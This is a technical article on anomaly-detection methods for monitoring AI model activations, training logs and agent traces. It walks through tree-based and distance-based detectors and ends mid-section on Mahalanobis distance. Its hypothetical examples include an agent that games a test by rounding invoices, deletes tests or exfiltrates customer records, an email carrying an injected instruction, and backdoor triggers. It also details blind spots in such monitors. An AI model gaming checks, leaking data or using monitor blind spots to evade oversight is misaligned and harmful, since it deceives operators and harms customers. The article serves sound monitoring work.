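# Anomaly detection on AI model internals, logs and agent telemetry

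## What an anomaly is and what the detectors read

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ markedly from the normal pattern in a dataset. Statisticians began studying the problem in the nineteenth century, and hospitals, banks, factories and security teams now use it to monitor their systems. The same methods apply to data AI systems produce: the numbers inside a neural network as it runs, the measurements engineers log while training one, and the records AI agents leave. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop to finish a task.

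*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates significantly from "some concept of normality". In practice, a detector learns what is normal from a set of observations called the reference data. It describes each new observation by a handful or a few thousand numbers, called features, and computes an anomaly score that measures how much the observation differs from the reference data. The same observation can therefore be ordinary or highly unusual depending on the reference data used. A high score means that the observation is unusual relative to that data, and someone still has to find out whether anything went wrong.

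### Errors, harm, novelty and drift

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, and a developer asks it to fix a failing test in the billing service. The reference data are last month's 5,000 sessions with the agent. Most contain 10 to 30 tool calls, nearly all of them file reads, edits, shell commands and test runs. The developer's session has 22 calls and takes six minutes.

The agent might make an error without raising its anomaly score. Suppose it makes the test pass by rounding every invoice down, and the bug ships. The score stays low because the call count, timing and mix of tools all look like last month's. Network timeouts are also errors, but if they occur in half of all sessions, a detector will treat them as normal.

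The agent might instead do something harmful, such as using one of its 22 calls to run a shell command that sends a file of customer records to an outside server. Many harmless sessions also contain a shell command, so a detector whose only features are counts and durations has almost no information to distinguish this session from those. It would need a feature such as the destination address.

Now suppose the billing team connected a database tool yesterday, and this is the first session to use it. The score rises sharply because no reference session contains such a call, yet the agent is doing what the team wanted. This is a novelty, something new but legitimate. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (Ulrich, Krňávek and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any anomaly absent from the training data, malicious or not. The narrower sense is more useful to a person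 deciding whether to stop an agent.

Drift affects the whole stream of sessions, and Cao and colleagues describe it as a change in the data distribution over time. For example, the company might switch to a newer model that checks its work more often, raising the typical session from 18 tool calls to 40. If the billing session had 41 calls, it would be unusual compared with last month's sessions but normal for this week. A detector with old reference data will flag nearly every session until someone updates that data.

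### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Cao and colleagues sort anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single observation that differs from most of the data. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in the context where it occurs. A collective anomaly is a group of observations that are unusual together, though each may look normal on its own. The examples below use invented values.

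| Type | Activations | Training curve | Agent trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | One prompt produces a vector far from every reference vector | The gradient norm (the size of the update direction) jumps from 0.5 to 40 at one step | A session makes 900 tool calls |
| Contextual | A vector typical of French text appears in an English-only service | The loss is 9, which is ordinary at step 50 and alarming at step 50,000 | A deployment command, routine in release work, appears in a session about fixing a test |
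| Collective | Within an hour, 300 accounts send prompts with nearly identical vectors | The loss stays flat for 2,000 steps, with every value inside the usual range | The agent reads one file 30 times in a row |

Which kinds of anomaly a detector can find depends on its features. Adding the step number or task type as a feature turns many contextual anomalies into point anomalies. Collective anomalies need features that cover several observations, such as the number of repeated reads in the last 20 calls. A detector that scores each file read separately will treat each one as normal, even if an agent repeats the read 30 times.

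Cao and colleagues also distinguish low-level anomalies in images and text, such as a scratch in a texture, from semantic ones. Their example of a semantic anomaly is a picture of one iris species among pictures of another, with a similar texture but a different shape. The distinction also applies to prompts. A detector meant to catch unfamiliar subjects may mostly catch odd formatting, because both differ from the reference data.

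### What is known about the reference data

The strongest starting point is trusted data, meaning observations that someone has vouched for. In the billing example, engineers might read 500 sessions and keep only the sound ones. Ulrich and colleagues call this setting novelty detection and describe it as semi-supervised because the training data all belong to one class. Reviewing takes time, and a small, clean collection leaves out a lot of legitimate behaviour, which the detector then scores as anomalous.

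More often, nobody has reviewed the sessions, and the company looks for unusual ones among all 5,000 from last month, anomalies included. Ulrich and colleagues call this unsupervised task outlier detection. Here, the isolation methods that Cao and colleagues survey rely on the assumption that anomalies are few and different from the other sessions. If the agent had deleted awkward tests in a fifth of its sessions, deletion would count as normal behavior, and no scoring method would flag it.

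An anomaly detection method built for unlabelled data can give misleading scores to points unlike those it was trained on. Ulrich and colleagues show this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest. They build one tree from twelve points in two clusters, one around (25, 90) and the other around (95, 20), and then score a new point at (25, 20), which belongs to neither. The new point is five splits deep, while (105, 20), a member of the second cluster, is only two splits deep. Since fewer splits mean more anomalous, the tree scores the new point as more normal than the cluster member. Averaging over many trees reduces the noise from any single tree, but every tree in the forest places its splits without any data from the empty region around the new point, so averaging doesn't remove the cause.

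In the remaining setting, failures are labelled. For example, a model might be trained to distinguish 200 sessions that leaked data from 5,000 that didn't. This is classification, although many papers call it anomaly detection. A classifier trained on known failures may give a low score to a new kind of failure. An anomaly detector learns only what normal data looks like, so it has some chance of catching failures that nobody anticipated, but it also flags harmless novelties. Because of these differences, a good result for one method is only weak evidence about how well the other works.

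A detector is still an anomaly detector if researchers use labels only to evaluate the finished version. If they also use labels to choose the best layer, feature set or threshold, the method depends on knowledge of the failures, and its reported performance will be inflated.

### Activations

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own contribution. Leaving out some rescaling, the step is:

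h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running sum h the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input, and detectors often read activations from the residual stream.

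The width of the residual stream is the number of features a detector gets for each token at each layer. It is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers), 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B (32 layers) and 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B (126 layers). A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 131 million residual-stream numbers in the 8B model. Simple detectors don't use all of these. A common shortcut is to pick one layer and keep only the vector at the last token, or the average over tokens, which leaves 4,096 numbers.

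Those numbers have no units, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. They're also specific to the model. Coordinate 812 in one network is unrelated to coordinate 812 in another, so the reference vectors have to come from the same model and layer.

### Training metrics

At each training step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the prediction error (the loss), calculates which direction to change the weights in to reduce it, and updates them. Engineers typically log the loss, the gradient norm, the learning rate (which scales the update) and the number of tokens processed per second. They usually log the loss on held-out data less often. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its outputs, they also log measurements such as the average reward and response length.

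A training run of 100,000 steps with 20 metrics gives two million numbers, less than a sixtieth of what the single prompt above produced. Finding anomalies in them is still difficult because the steps are not interchangeable. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, the learning rate follows a schedule, and the loss is supposed to fall. Engineers can compare a step with recent steps in the same run or with the same stage of earlier runs, and it can look anomalous in one comparison and normal in the other.

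### Logs and traces

A trace is the ordered record of one agent run. It consists of spans, and each span records one operation with its start time, end time, status and named attributes. Spans can nest, so the span for a tool call can sit inside the span for the agent's turn that led to it.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises telemetry across software, has conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight standard operations, including invoking an agent, executing a tool, retrieving documents and chatting with a model. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of each model call to include the operation, the provider and, if the call failed, an error type. It recommends recording token counts, sampling settings and the reason the model stopped. Recording prompts, responses and system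 instructions is opt-in, and the document warns that prompts and responses are likely to contain sensitive data.

In April 2026 both documents still had the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old site, now directs readers to a separate repository. Older instrumentation still emits the older version by default, so two services can describe the same behaviour under different attribute names. A detector that doesn't account for this will include the naming difference in its anomaly score.

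Developers can now get these records with little work. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta on 14 October that exports traces from the company's Managed Agents, Messages API and software development kits. The traces follow the OpenTelemetry conventions and include latency, token counts and identifiers for each agent turn, model call and tool use.

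For its Agent SDK, which runs the coding agent Claude Code underneath, Anthropic documents the span tree in detail. Part of the billing session might look like this, with invented values:

```
claude_code.interaction                  372 s
  claude_code.llm_request                4.1 s   12,300 tokens in, 240 out
  claude_code.tool (Bash)                 95 s
    claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user      81 s
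    claude_code.tool.execution            14 s   ERROR
```

The top span covers one turn, from receiving a prompt to producing a response, and a session identifier links the turns. If the agent starts a subagent, the subagent's spans nest under the tool call that launched it. In this example, the agent waited 81 seconds for a permission decision. The tool span's total duration includes that wait, so a detector that uses the duration as a feature could flag the session because a developer was slow to respond.

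According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, only model requests, tool executions and hooks (scripts that run at set points) can end with the status ERROR. The enclosing tool span never does, so counting errors on that span gives zero for every session.

By default the spans also leave out prompt text, the details of tool inputs and the content of tool results. This is a sensible privacy choice, but it means that the shell command in the session that uploaded customer records leaves much the same span as a harmless one. Separate log events can supply some of the missing detail. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi lists five kinds that the security team at Elastic, a search and monitoring company, collects: model requests, tool results, permission decisions, user prompts and API errors. Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments in these events unless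 someone chooses to include them, whereas Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, includes them.

Records also go missing. Anthropic warns that export failures are silent by default, that failed requests may lack token counts, and that killing the process loses any data still in the buffer. Runs that fail or are killed are therefore among the most likely to have incomplete traces. Replacing a missing token count with zero creates an anomaly that the agent didn't cause.

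### Measuring a detector

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer labels ten sessions, two as failures and eight as normal. The failures score 0.9 and 0.5. Two of the normal sessions score 0.7 and 0.6, and the other six score 0.4 or less.

AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each failure here with each normal session gives 16 pairs. The failure that scored 0.9 is higher in all eight of its pairs, and the one that scored 0.5 is higher in six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

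The other measures depend on the alarm threshold. At 0.65 the detector flags two sessions, one failure and one normal. Recall, the share of failures that it catches, is one half. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are failures, is also one half, and the false positive rate, the share of normal sessions that it flags, is one in eight. At 0.45 the detector flags both failures and two normal sessions, so recall rises to 1, precision stays at one half and the false positive rate doubles to a quarter. AUROC is the same at both settings because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If failures were much rarer than two in ten, the same false positive rate would mean far lower precision.

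All four figures depend on what the reviewer labelled. If the labels mark data leaks, flagging the first use of the new database tool counts as a false positive, however unusual that use was.

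## How trees score a point, in a batch and in a stream

The scores in the ten-session example were invented, but one widely used family of detectors computes real ones with random trees. Each tree divides the observations into smaller and smaller groups with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a session has more than 27 tool calls. The tests work without being tuned to find failures because a random test is more likely to split the observations at a wide gap than at a narrow one, so an observation with a lot of empty space around it ends up alone after a few tests.

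Isolation forest does this for a batch, with all its reference data available at once. Half-space trees, random cut forest and online isolation forest adapt the idea to a stream, where the detector updates as each observation arrives.

### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced isolation forest in 2008, and it remains a standard baseline. The algorithm, which Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, lay out before proposing their own, builds each tree like this:

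1. Draw a random subsample of the reference data, usually 256 observations.
2. Pick one feature at random, giving every feature the same chance.
3. Pick a split value at random between that feature's smallest and largest values among the points at hand, and send each point left or right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until a point is alone, the remaining points are identical, or the tree reaches its depth limit.

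To score a new observation x, the detector runs it down every tree and counts the splits it passes. The count is the path length h(x), and E[h(x)] is its average over all the trees, of which there are typically 100. The score is:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here n is the size of the subsample and H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which is close to ln(m) + 0.577. The quantity c(n) is the average path length in a binary search tree built on n points in random order. This long-known result applies because isolation trees have the same structure.

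For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c is 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. An observation with an average path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.2), or about 0.76. An average path of 10.2 gives a score of exactly 0.5, and an average path of 15 gives about 0.36. A score of 0.5 therefore means an ordinary path length, not a 50% chance of a fault.

A path length of 10.2 is possible even though the depth limit for 256 points is usually 8, because a leaf at the limit may still contain several points. For a leaf with m points, the algorithm adds c(m) to the depth as an estimate of the splits it skipped. If 20 points share a leaf at depth 8, each gets a path length of 8 + 5.2, or 13.2.

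Szalai and Horváth calculate a point's exact average path length for a single feature without growing any trees. Their formula assumes a forest of infinitely many trees with no subsampling or depth limit. Each gap between neighbouring values contributes its length divided by the distance from the point to the gap's far end, and the average path length is the sum of these ratios. Each ratio is the chance that a cut lands in that gap before one lands anywhere between the gap and the point.

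Suppose five sessions have 10, 12, 14, 16 and 40 tool calls. For the session with 40 calls, the sum is 24/24 + 2/26 + 2/28 + 2/30, or about 1.2. For the session with 14, it is 2/2 + 2/2 + 2/4 + 24/26, or about 3.4. Since c(5) is about 2.57, the two sessions score 0.72 and 0.40. The session with 10 calls scores 0.49, higher than the session with 14, only because it is at the edge of the group.

Subsampling saves time and helps with masking, where anomalies are harder to isolate because they resemble each other. Suppose 40 of last month's 5,000 billing sessions ran out of control and made around 900 calls each. In the full dataset they form a dense group, and separating one from the other 39 takes several cuts. A subsample of 256 sessions contains about two of them, so the trees isolate each one almost immediately.

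A fully grown tree on 256 points has 511 nodes, so 100 trees have at most 51,100, however large the dataset. The trees don't change once they are built, so if the company switches to a model that makes more tool calls, the forest still compares new sessions with last month's until someone rebuilds it. Cao and colleagues describe a streaming version, iForestASD, that rebuilds the forest whenever the share of recent observations flagged as anomalous passes a threshold.

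### Half-space trees

*Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* (Tan, Ting and Liu, 2011) proposed trees that never need rebuilding, because the algorithm builds them before any data arrive. Incoming data change only the counts stored in the trees.

The method assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1. For each feature in each tree, the algorithm draws a random number s between 0 and 1 and sets a working range of s ± 2 × max(s, 1 − s). This range extends past 0 and 1 to leave room for values outside the expected interval. At every node, the algorithm picks a random feature and cuts that feature's current range in half, until the tree reaches a fixed depth. It then runs a window of reference observations through the tree and counts how many reach each node.

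The score of a new observation in one tree is:

score = count × 2^depth

where the count and depth are those of the leaf it reaches. A leaf at depth d covers 1/2^d of the working space, so multiplying the count by 2^d gives a rough measure of density. The detector adds up the scores from all the trees.

This example tree has depth 2 and uses two features: the number of tool calls, scaled so that 1 means 100 calls, and the share of calls that failed. If s = 0.4 for calls, the working range is 0.4 ± 1.2, or −0.8 to 1.6, and its midpoint is 0.4. If s = 0.3 for failures, the range is −1.1 to 1.7 and its midpoint is 0.3. The root happens to split on calls, and both nodes below it on failures. The table uses two invented windows of 100 sessions each. Between the two windows, the company switches to the model that makes more calls.

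| Region | Count in window 1 | Score during window 2 | Count in window 2 | Score during window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 calls, under 30% failed | 80 | 320 | 30 | 120 |
| Under 40 calls, 30% or more failed | 12 | 48 | 5 | 20 |
| 40 calls or more, under 30% failed | 7 | 28 | 60 | 240 |
| 40 calls or more, 30% or more failed | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

A session with 41 calls and one failure gets a low score of 28 during window 2. While the detector scores window 2, it also counts that window's sessions in a separate set of counters. When the window is full, the new counts replace all the old ones, and an identical session now scores 240. The detector has therefore adapted completely after 100 sessions. It would have adapted in the same way if a fault had caused the extra calls.

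In half-space trees, a low score means an anomaly, the opposite of isolation forest. Some software reverses this. According to its documentation, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.anomaly_detection.HalfSpaceTrees* treats values above a threshold as anomalies. Anyone who changes libraries without checking the direction could review the most ordinary sessions and miss the anomalous ones.

PySAD, another library, uses 25 trees of depth 15 and a window of 100 observations by default. A tree of that depth has 32,768 leaves, nearly all empty when only 100 observations have passed through, so many different sessions would tie at zero. The 2011 algorithm reduces the ties by stopping at the first node whose count is below a set size and scoring the observation there. Tan and colleagues are right that memory use is constant, since the trees don't grow with the stream, but at these settings the 25 trees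 have about 1.6 million nodes in total.

Ntroumpogiannis, Giannoulis and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested a different version of half-space trees, which adds each window's counts to the existing ones instead of replacing them. They point out that these counts can only increase, so a region that was busy early in the stream looks normal forever. They therefore also built a version that subtracts old observations. Their results below are for those two versions and may not hold for the 2011 design.

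### Random cut forest

Isolation forest chooses each feature to cut on with equal probability, including uninformative ones. Random cut forest, which dates from 2016, chooses features in proportion to their range. If three features have ranges of 80, 15 and 5 at a node, it cuts on them with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. An extreme value widens its feature's range, making a cut on that feature more likely.

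The rule makes the choice of units important. If one feature is a session's duration in milliseconds and another is its number of errors, almost every cut will fall on duration. Isolation forest doesn't have this problem, because changing a feature's units doesn't affect how often the algorithm picks that feature or which points a cut separates.

Each node of a random cut tree stores a bounding box, the smallest box that contains all the points below it. These boxes let the algorithm insert a new point without rebuilding the tree. Suppose the number of tool calls is the only feature, the sessions under the root have between 10 and 40 calls, and a session with 100 calls arrives. The range grows to 10–100, and the algorithm draws a cut from it at random. With probability 60/90 the cut lands between 40 and 100, and the new session splits off above everything else in the tree. Otherwise the root's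 existing cut stays, the session moves down one level, and the algorithm repeats the draw there. To delete a point, the algorithm removes its leaf and replaces the leaf's parent with the neighbouring branch. The updated tree follows the same probability distribution as one built from scratch on the current points, so a long stream of updates doesn't degrade it.

The score measures how much a point's presence changes the tree. If someone removes a point, everything in the neighbouring branch moves up one level, so the number of points in that branch measures the displacement. For a session that splits off at the root of a 256-point tree, the displacement is 255. But suppose two almost identical sessions both leaked data. Each has only the other as its neighbour, and removing one displaces a single point. The algorithm therefore looks at every node on the path from the leaf up to the root and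 computes:

displacement = points in the neighbouring branch / points under this node

For the leaking pair, the ratio is 1/1 at the leaf and 254/2, or 127, one level higher. The score, called collusive displacement, is the largest ratio on the path in each tree, averaged over the trees. High values indicate anomalies and, unlike isolation forest's scores, can exceed 1.

When the tree exceeds its maximum number of leaves, the algorithm deletes the oldest point, so the reference data change one observation at a time. The leaves store the observations themselves, so a forest built on activations retains recent users' activation vectors.

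In *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection*, Ma, Ghojogh and colleagues (2020) keep the random cuts but score points by path length, using isolation forest's formula. They choose features by range and insert points into existing trees in much the same way. In their experiments, the hybrid mostly did better than isolation forest on batches. A threshold of 0.5 worked well on batches, but on streams they got better results by clustering the scores into two groups and flagging the group with the higher average. Inserting new points changes the trees, so an old session's score can change from one week to the next. They suggest rescoring at least the most recent observations after each update.

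### Online isolation forest

Online isolation forest, from 2024, still uses path length, but its trees can grow and shrink. *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (Paupério, Risca and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A tree begins as one bin covering all the data. When the number of observations in a bin passes a threshold, the bin splits in two at a random value of a random feature. The threshold rises with depth, so deeper bins need more observations before they split.

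A sliding window holds the most recent observations. When one leaves the window, the algorithm subtracts it from the count of every bin on its path and merges any pair of bins that no longer has enough observations to justify the split. The trees are therefore deep in dense regions, and regions that no longer receive observations gradually merge back into a single large bin.

The score is:

s(x) = 2^(−E[depth] / log2(ω/η))

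where ω is the window size and η sets the splitting threshold. Take a window of 2,048 observations and a threshold that starts at 32 and doubles at each level. After six doublings the threshold equals the whole window, so 6 is about as deep as a tree can go, and log2(2,048/32) is also 6. An observation that lands at an average depth of 2 scores 0.79, and one at depth 6 scores 0.5.

Online isolation forest bases its splits on where the data are, which half-space trees don't do, and it doesn't need a separate leaf for each observation as random cut forest does. In its developers' experiments, it was about as accurate as other online detectors, close in accuracy to periodically retrained batch detectors, and faster than all of them.

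### Memory, updates and forgetting

| Detector | What it stores | Work for each new observation | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Trees built on small subsamples | One path per tree to score it, no update | Nothing until someone rebuilds the forest |
| Half-space trees | Full trees of fixed depth, two counts per node | One path per tree | The whole reference window, each time a new one fills up |
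| Random cut forest | The recent observations, with a tree and bounding boxes over them | An insertion and usually a deletion in each tree | The oldest observation |
| Online isolation forest | The observations in the window, plus bins and counts | One path to add it and one to remove the oldest | The oldest observation |

All four use bounded memory, even on an endless stream. A window of 2,048 activation vectors with 4,096 numbers each alone takes up about 34 MB at four bytes per number, but half-space trees don't store the vectors.

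Random cut forest was the slowest of the ten online detectors that Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues timed, but it is unclear how much slower. In their table, processing a window took an average of 1.16 seconds with half-space trees and 2,107 seconds with random cut forest, a ratio of about 1,800, but they describe the difference in the text as one order of magnitude. They wrote both implementations in Java, so the finding that half-space trees are faster is more trustworthy than comparisons with detectors in C++, Matlab or Python.

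### Thousands of features

An agent session might have 20 features, but a single activation vector from Llama 3 8B has 4,096. With 100 trees of depth 8, an observation goes through at most 800 tests. If each test uses a randomly chosen coordinate, the chance that none of them uses a particular one is (1 − 1/4,096)^800, or about 82%. The trees will therefore usually score an activation that is abnormal in only one coordinate without testing that coordinate.

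Even when a test hits the right coordinate, the effect is tiny. If the test shortens the path in one tree by 7 splits and the other 99 trees stay at the ordinary 10.2, the average falls by 0.07 and the score rises from 0.500 to about 0.502. Adding trees doesn't help much, because it reduces random noise in the score without strengthening the signal. About 1,530 trees would give a 95% chance of testing the coordinate at least once, but the few trees that test it would be averaged with more than 1,500 others.

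Half-space trees handle high-dimensional data less well. At PySAD's default settings, an observation goes through at most 375 tests, so a given coordinate goes untested about 91% of the time. The wide working range also wastes splits. When a path splits on the same feature a second time, the midpoint falls at or beyond the edge of the interval from 0 to 1, where there should be no data to separate. Schneider, Ertel and Ramos argue more generally in *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) that random splits of a very high-dimensional space are too coarse for anomaly detection.

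Random cut forest does better when the deviation is very large. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates have a range of 1 and a new vector lies 10 units outside the range on one of them. The root cut has a 10/4,106 chance of separating it, or about 0.2%. At 1,000 units outside, the chance is 1,000/5,096, or about 20%. About 20 trees in a forest of 100 would then separate the vector at the root, which is enough to detect it.

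Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues found the same weakness in data with far fewer dimensions. They used synthetic datasets of 875 observations, including 18 anomalies that show up only in a particular combination of two to five features, and increased the total number of features from 20 to 100. They ranked the observations from most to least anomalous and measured average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each true anomaly in the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.02 and a perfect one 1. The highest score for any online detector was 0.16. Isolation forest got worse as soon as they added 20 irrelevant features.

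Anomaly detection can still work on wide data. On the three widest real datasets in the same study, with 617 to 1,555 features, a batch method called local outlier factor had an AUROC above 0.75. It compares the density around each point with the density around its neighbours, using every feature to calculate distances. Another option is to average 4,096 coordinates down to a few summary features before building a forest, but the choice of summaries determines which anomalies the forest can find.

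### Cutting at an angle

All four forests test one feature at a time, so every cut is parallel to an axis and every region is a box. This is why a point at (25, 20) misleadingly scored as normal in Ulrich and colleagues' example, although it belonged to neither cluster. Its first coordinate is typical of one cluster and its second is typical of the other. The cuts that divide the clusters extend across the empty corner where the point lies, so it goes through extra splits and looks normal. Cao and colleagues describe the problem more generally, saying that such cuts hide anomalies that line up with normal clusters along the axes.

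Oblique splits compare a weighted sum of several features, such as 0.6 × calls − 0.8 × errors, with a threshold, so the boundaries can run at any angle. SCiForest, one of the methods that Cao and colleagues survey, chooses the features and weights at random. Oblique splits matter for activations because the coordinate axes are fairly arbitrary. Rotating all the vectors together preserves the distances between them, but an axis-parallel forest built on the rotated vectors can give different scores.

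But random oblique splits don't solve the problem of thousands of features. Suppose an unusual prompt shifts the activation by 6.4 standard deviations along a direction that mixes all 4,096 coordinates equally. Assume for simplicity that the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. Each coordinate then moves by only 0.1 standard deviations (6.4 divided by the square root of 4,096), which an axis-parallel test can barely detect. A random oblique direction does no better on average, because in 4,096 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the shift, and the typical movement along it is again about 0.1 standard deviations. Finding the shift requires some information about which directions matter.

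Other methods don't use straight cuts. iNNE, also in Cao and colleagues' survey, draws a sphere around each sampled point that reaches as far as the point's nearest neighbour. A new observation outside all the spheres gets the maximum score of 1, so an anomaly in an empty corner no longer goes undetected unless a sphere happens to cover it.

Szalai and Horváth replace the random trees with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. They extend the one-feature formula to this tree by dividing the length of each line by the distance from the point being scored to the line's far end, then adding up the results. A low sum indicates an anomaly, as a short path does in isolation forest. Their method avoids isolation forest's boxes and its bias toward the axes. On ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly detection datasets, this gave little or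 no gain in average accuracy over isolation forest, though a version that averages many small spanning trees varied less between random seeds.

### How the streaming detectors compare

Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of these detectors, testing ten online and six batch detectors on 24 real datasets with between 3 and 1,555 features. The online detectors processed the data in windows of 128 observations, and the researchers repeated the runs 30 times for detectors that involve randomness. They tuned every detector separately for each dataset, which makes the comparison fair but uses labels that a team monitoring a new agent wouldn't have. They also shuffled the data and spread the anomalies evenly over the windows, so the tests contain no drift.

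In half of the datasets, at least nine of the 16 detectors had an AUROC under 0.6, which the researchers treat as close to guessing. XSTREAM was the best online detector. It combines features at random, then counts how many observations fall into the same bins at several levels of detail. For four of the ten online detectors, the table shows how many datasets each one ranked first on among the ten, and how far behind the winner it was on average.

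| Detector | Wins on average precision | Average gap | Wins on AUROC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTREAM | 4 | 19.2% | 9 | 3.6% |
| Half-space trees, counts only added | 2 | 15.8% | 2 | 7.9% |
| Half-space trees, old counts subtracted | 2 | 18.7% | 2 | 8.2% |
| Random cut forest | 1 | 20.2% | 1 | 11.8% |

On AUROC, XSTREAM was significantly better than random cut forest but not significantly better than half-space trees. The tree methods, including batch isolation forest, showed no statistically significant differences from one another. With 24 datasets, the test could have detected only large differences. Still, the result suggests that a team choosing between these forests for short, isolated anomalies can reasonably base the choice on speed and memory.

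The ranking changed completely for anomalies that last. The researchers ran the online detectors on five recordings of streaming applications built on Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. The recordings come from the Exathlon benchmark, which has 2,283 features, and include bursts of input, stalled input and process failures. These recordings are much closer to agent telemetry than the shuffled datasets are. XSTREAM and five other detectors had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on all five, the same as a detector that gives every observation the same score. Half-space trees scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on four recordings and 0.53 on the fifth. Random cut forest ranged from 0.50 to 0.89.

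Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues attribute much of this to forgetting. XSTREAM replaces all its counts after each window, so a fault that fills a window is then treated as normal. The 2011 half-space trees work the same way, but the versions that did well here keep older counts for longer, so the original design might well do worse on lasting faults. Gradually subtracting old counts increased the AUROC of half-space trees on all five recordings but lowered average precision on two of them.

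Slower forgetting only delayed the problem. Some faults lasted more than 40 consecutive windows, and by then the trees had adapted to them. When the application recovered, the detectors flagged its normal behaviour until they had adapted again. Every detector performed close to chance on a recording that contained two separate faults and a return to normal. An agent that repeats the same mistake for hours would produce similar data.

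The comparison predates online isolation forest, so the evidence on that method comes mainly from its developers' tests and from early applications. Paupério and colleagues used it to monitor nine electrical features of a Jacquard loom, a machine that weaves complex patterns. They report that the anomaly scores alone gave operators little to act on, and that measures of how much each feature mattered were more useful. These measures jumped when the factory changed raw materials between production runs, and at four other moments. The results are preliminary and include no labelled faults, so it is unclear which of the four moments, if any, reflected a problem with the loom.

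## Unusual activations

The loom's detector used nine numbers, but a detector on a language model's activations can have millions available for a single prompt. Engineers have to choose which to use, and that choice largely determines which anomalies the detector can find.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the billing company also runs its own copy of Llama 3 8B to sort customer emails. A new email is 1,000 tokens long, and one line in the middle tells the model to mark every invoice as paid. The reference data are 5,000 earlier emails that staff have checked. An engineer could score the new email like this:

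1. Run the email through the model and read the residual stream after layer 16.
2. Keep only the vector at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers.
3. Reduce these to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the reference vectors vary most.
4. Process the reference emails in the same way and calculate the mean and spread of their 50 numbers.
5. Measure how far the new email is from that mean, in units of the spread.

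If the reference vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution, a typical one is about 7 units from the mean and only 1% are beyond 8.7, so an email at 11 would stand out. The person who opens it might find the line about invoices, or that the customer wrote in Welsh.

An anomaly that is clear at one layer of a model can be hard to detect at another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model. Photographs degraded by effects such as noise and blur mostly overlapped with ordinary ones at the final layer but were separate from them at layers 4 and 7. The final layer worked best on another test set, which contained unfamiliar objects. Choosing the right layer therefore requires some idea of what the anomaly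 will look like.

The token position matters too. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the input because attention can carry information there from everything before it. But the model may not carry forward the information that the detector needs. Averaging over tokens can dilute a signal that appears in only a few of them. If the line about invoices takes up 20 of the 1,000 tokens and moves each of their vectors by 10 units in the same direction, the average moves by only 0.2.

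A detector can also miss cases if it stops checking too early. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and later sets off with a trigger phrase. On one model, the paper's detector flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67% after it also checked the answer.

PCA can discard the direction that distinguishes a rare anomaly, because it keeps the directions with the most variation and a rare anomaly adds little. Zhong and Raghunathan show this with a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The first two PCA directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10.

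They also cite a benchmark in which PCA had to detect concepts in activations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.695 when half the cases were positive and 0.038 when 1% were. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that flags everything would score 0.667 and 0.020 on the same mixes, so PCA barely beat that even when positives were common.

### Mahalanobis distance

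The distance in step 5 is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference data vary little.

For two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

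d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

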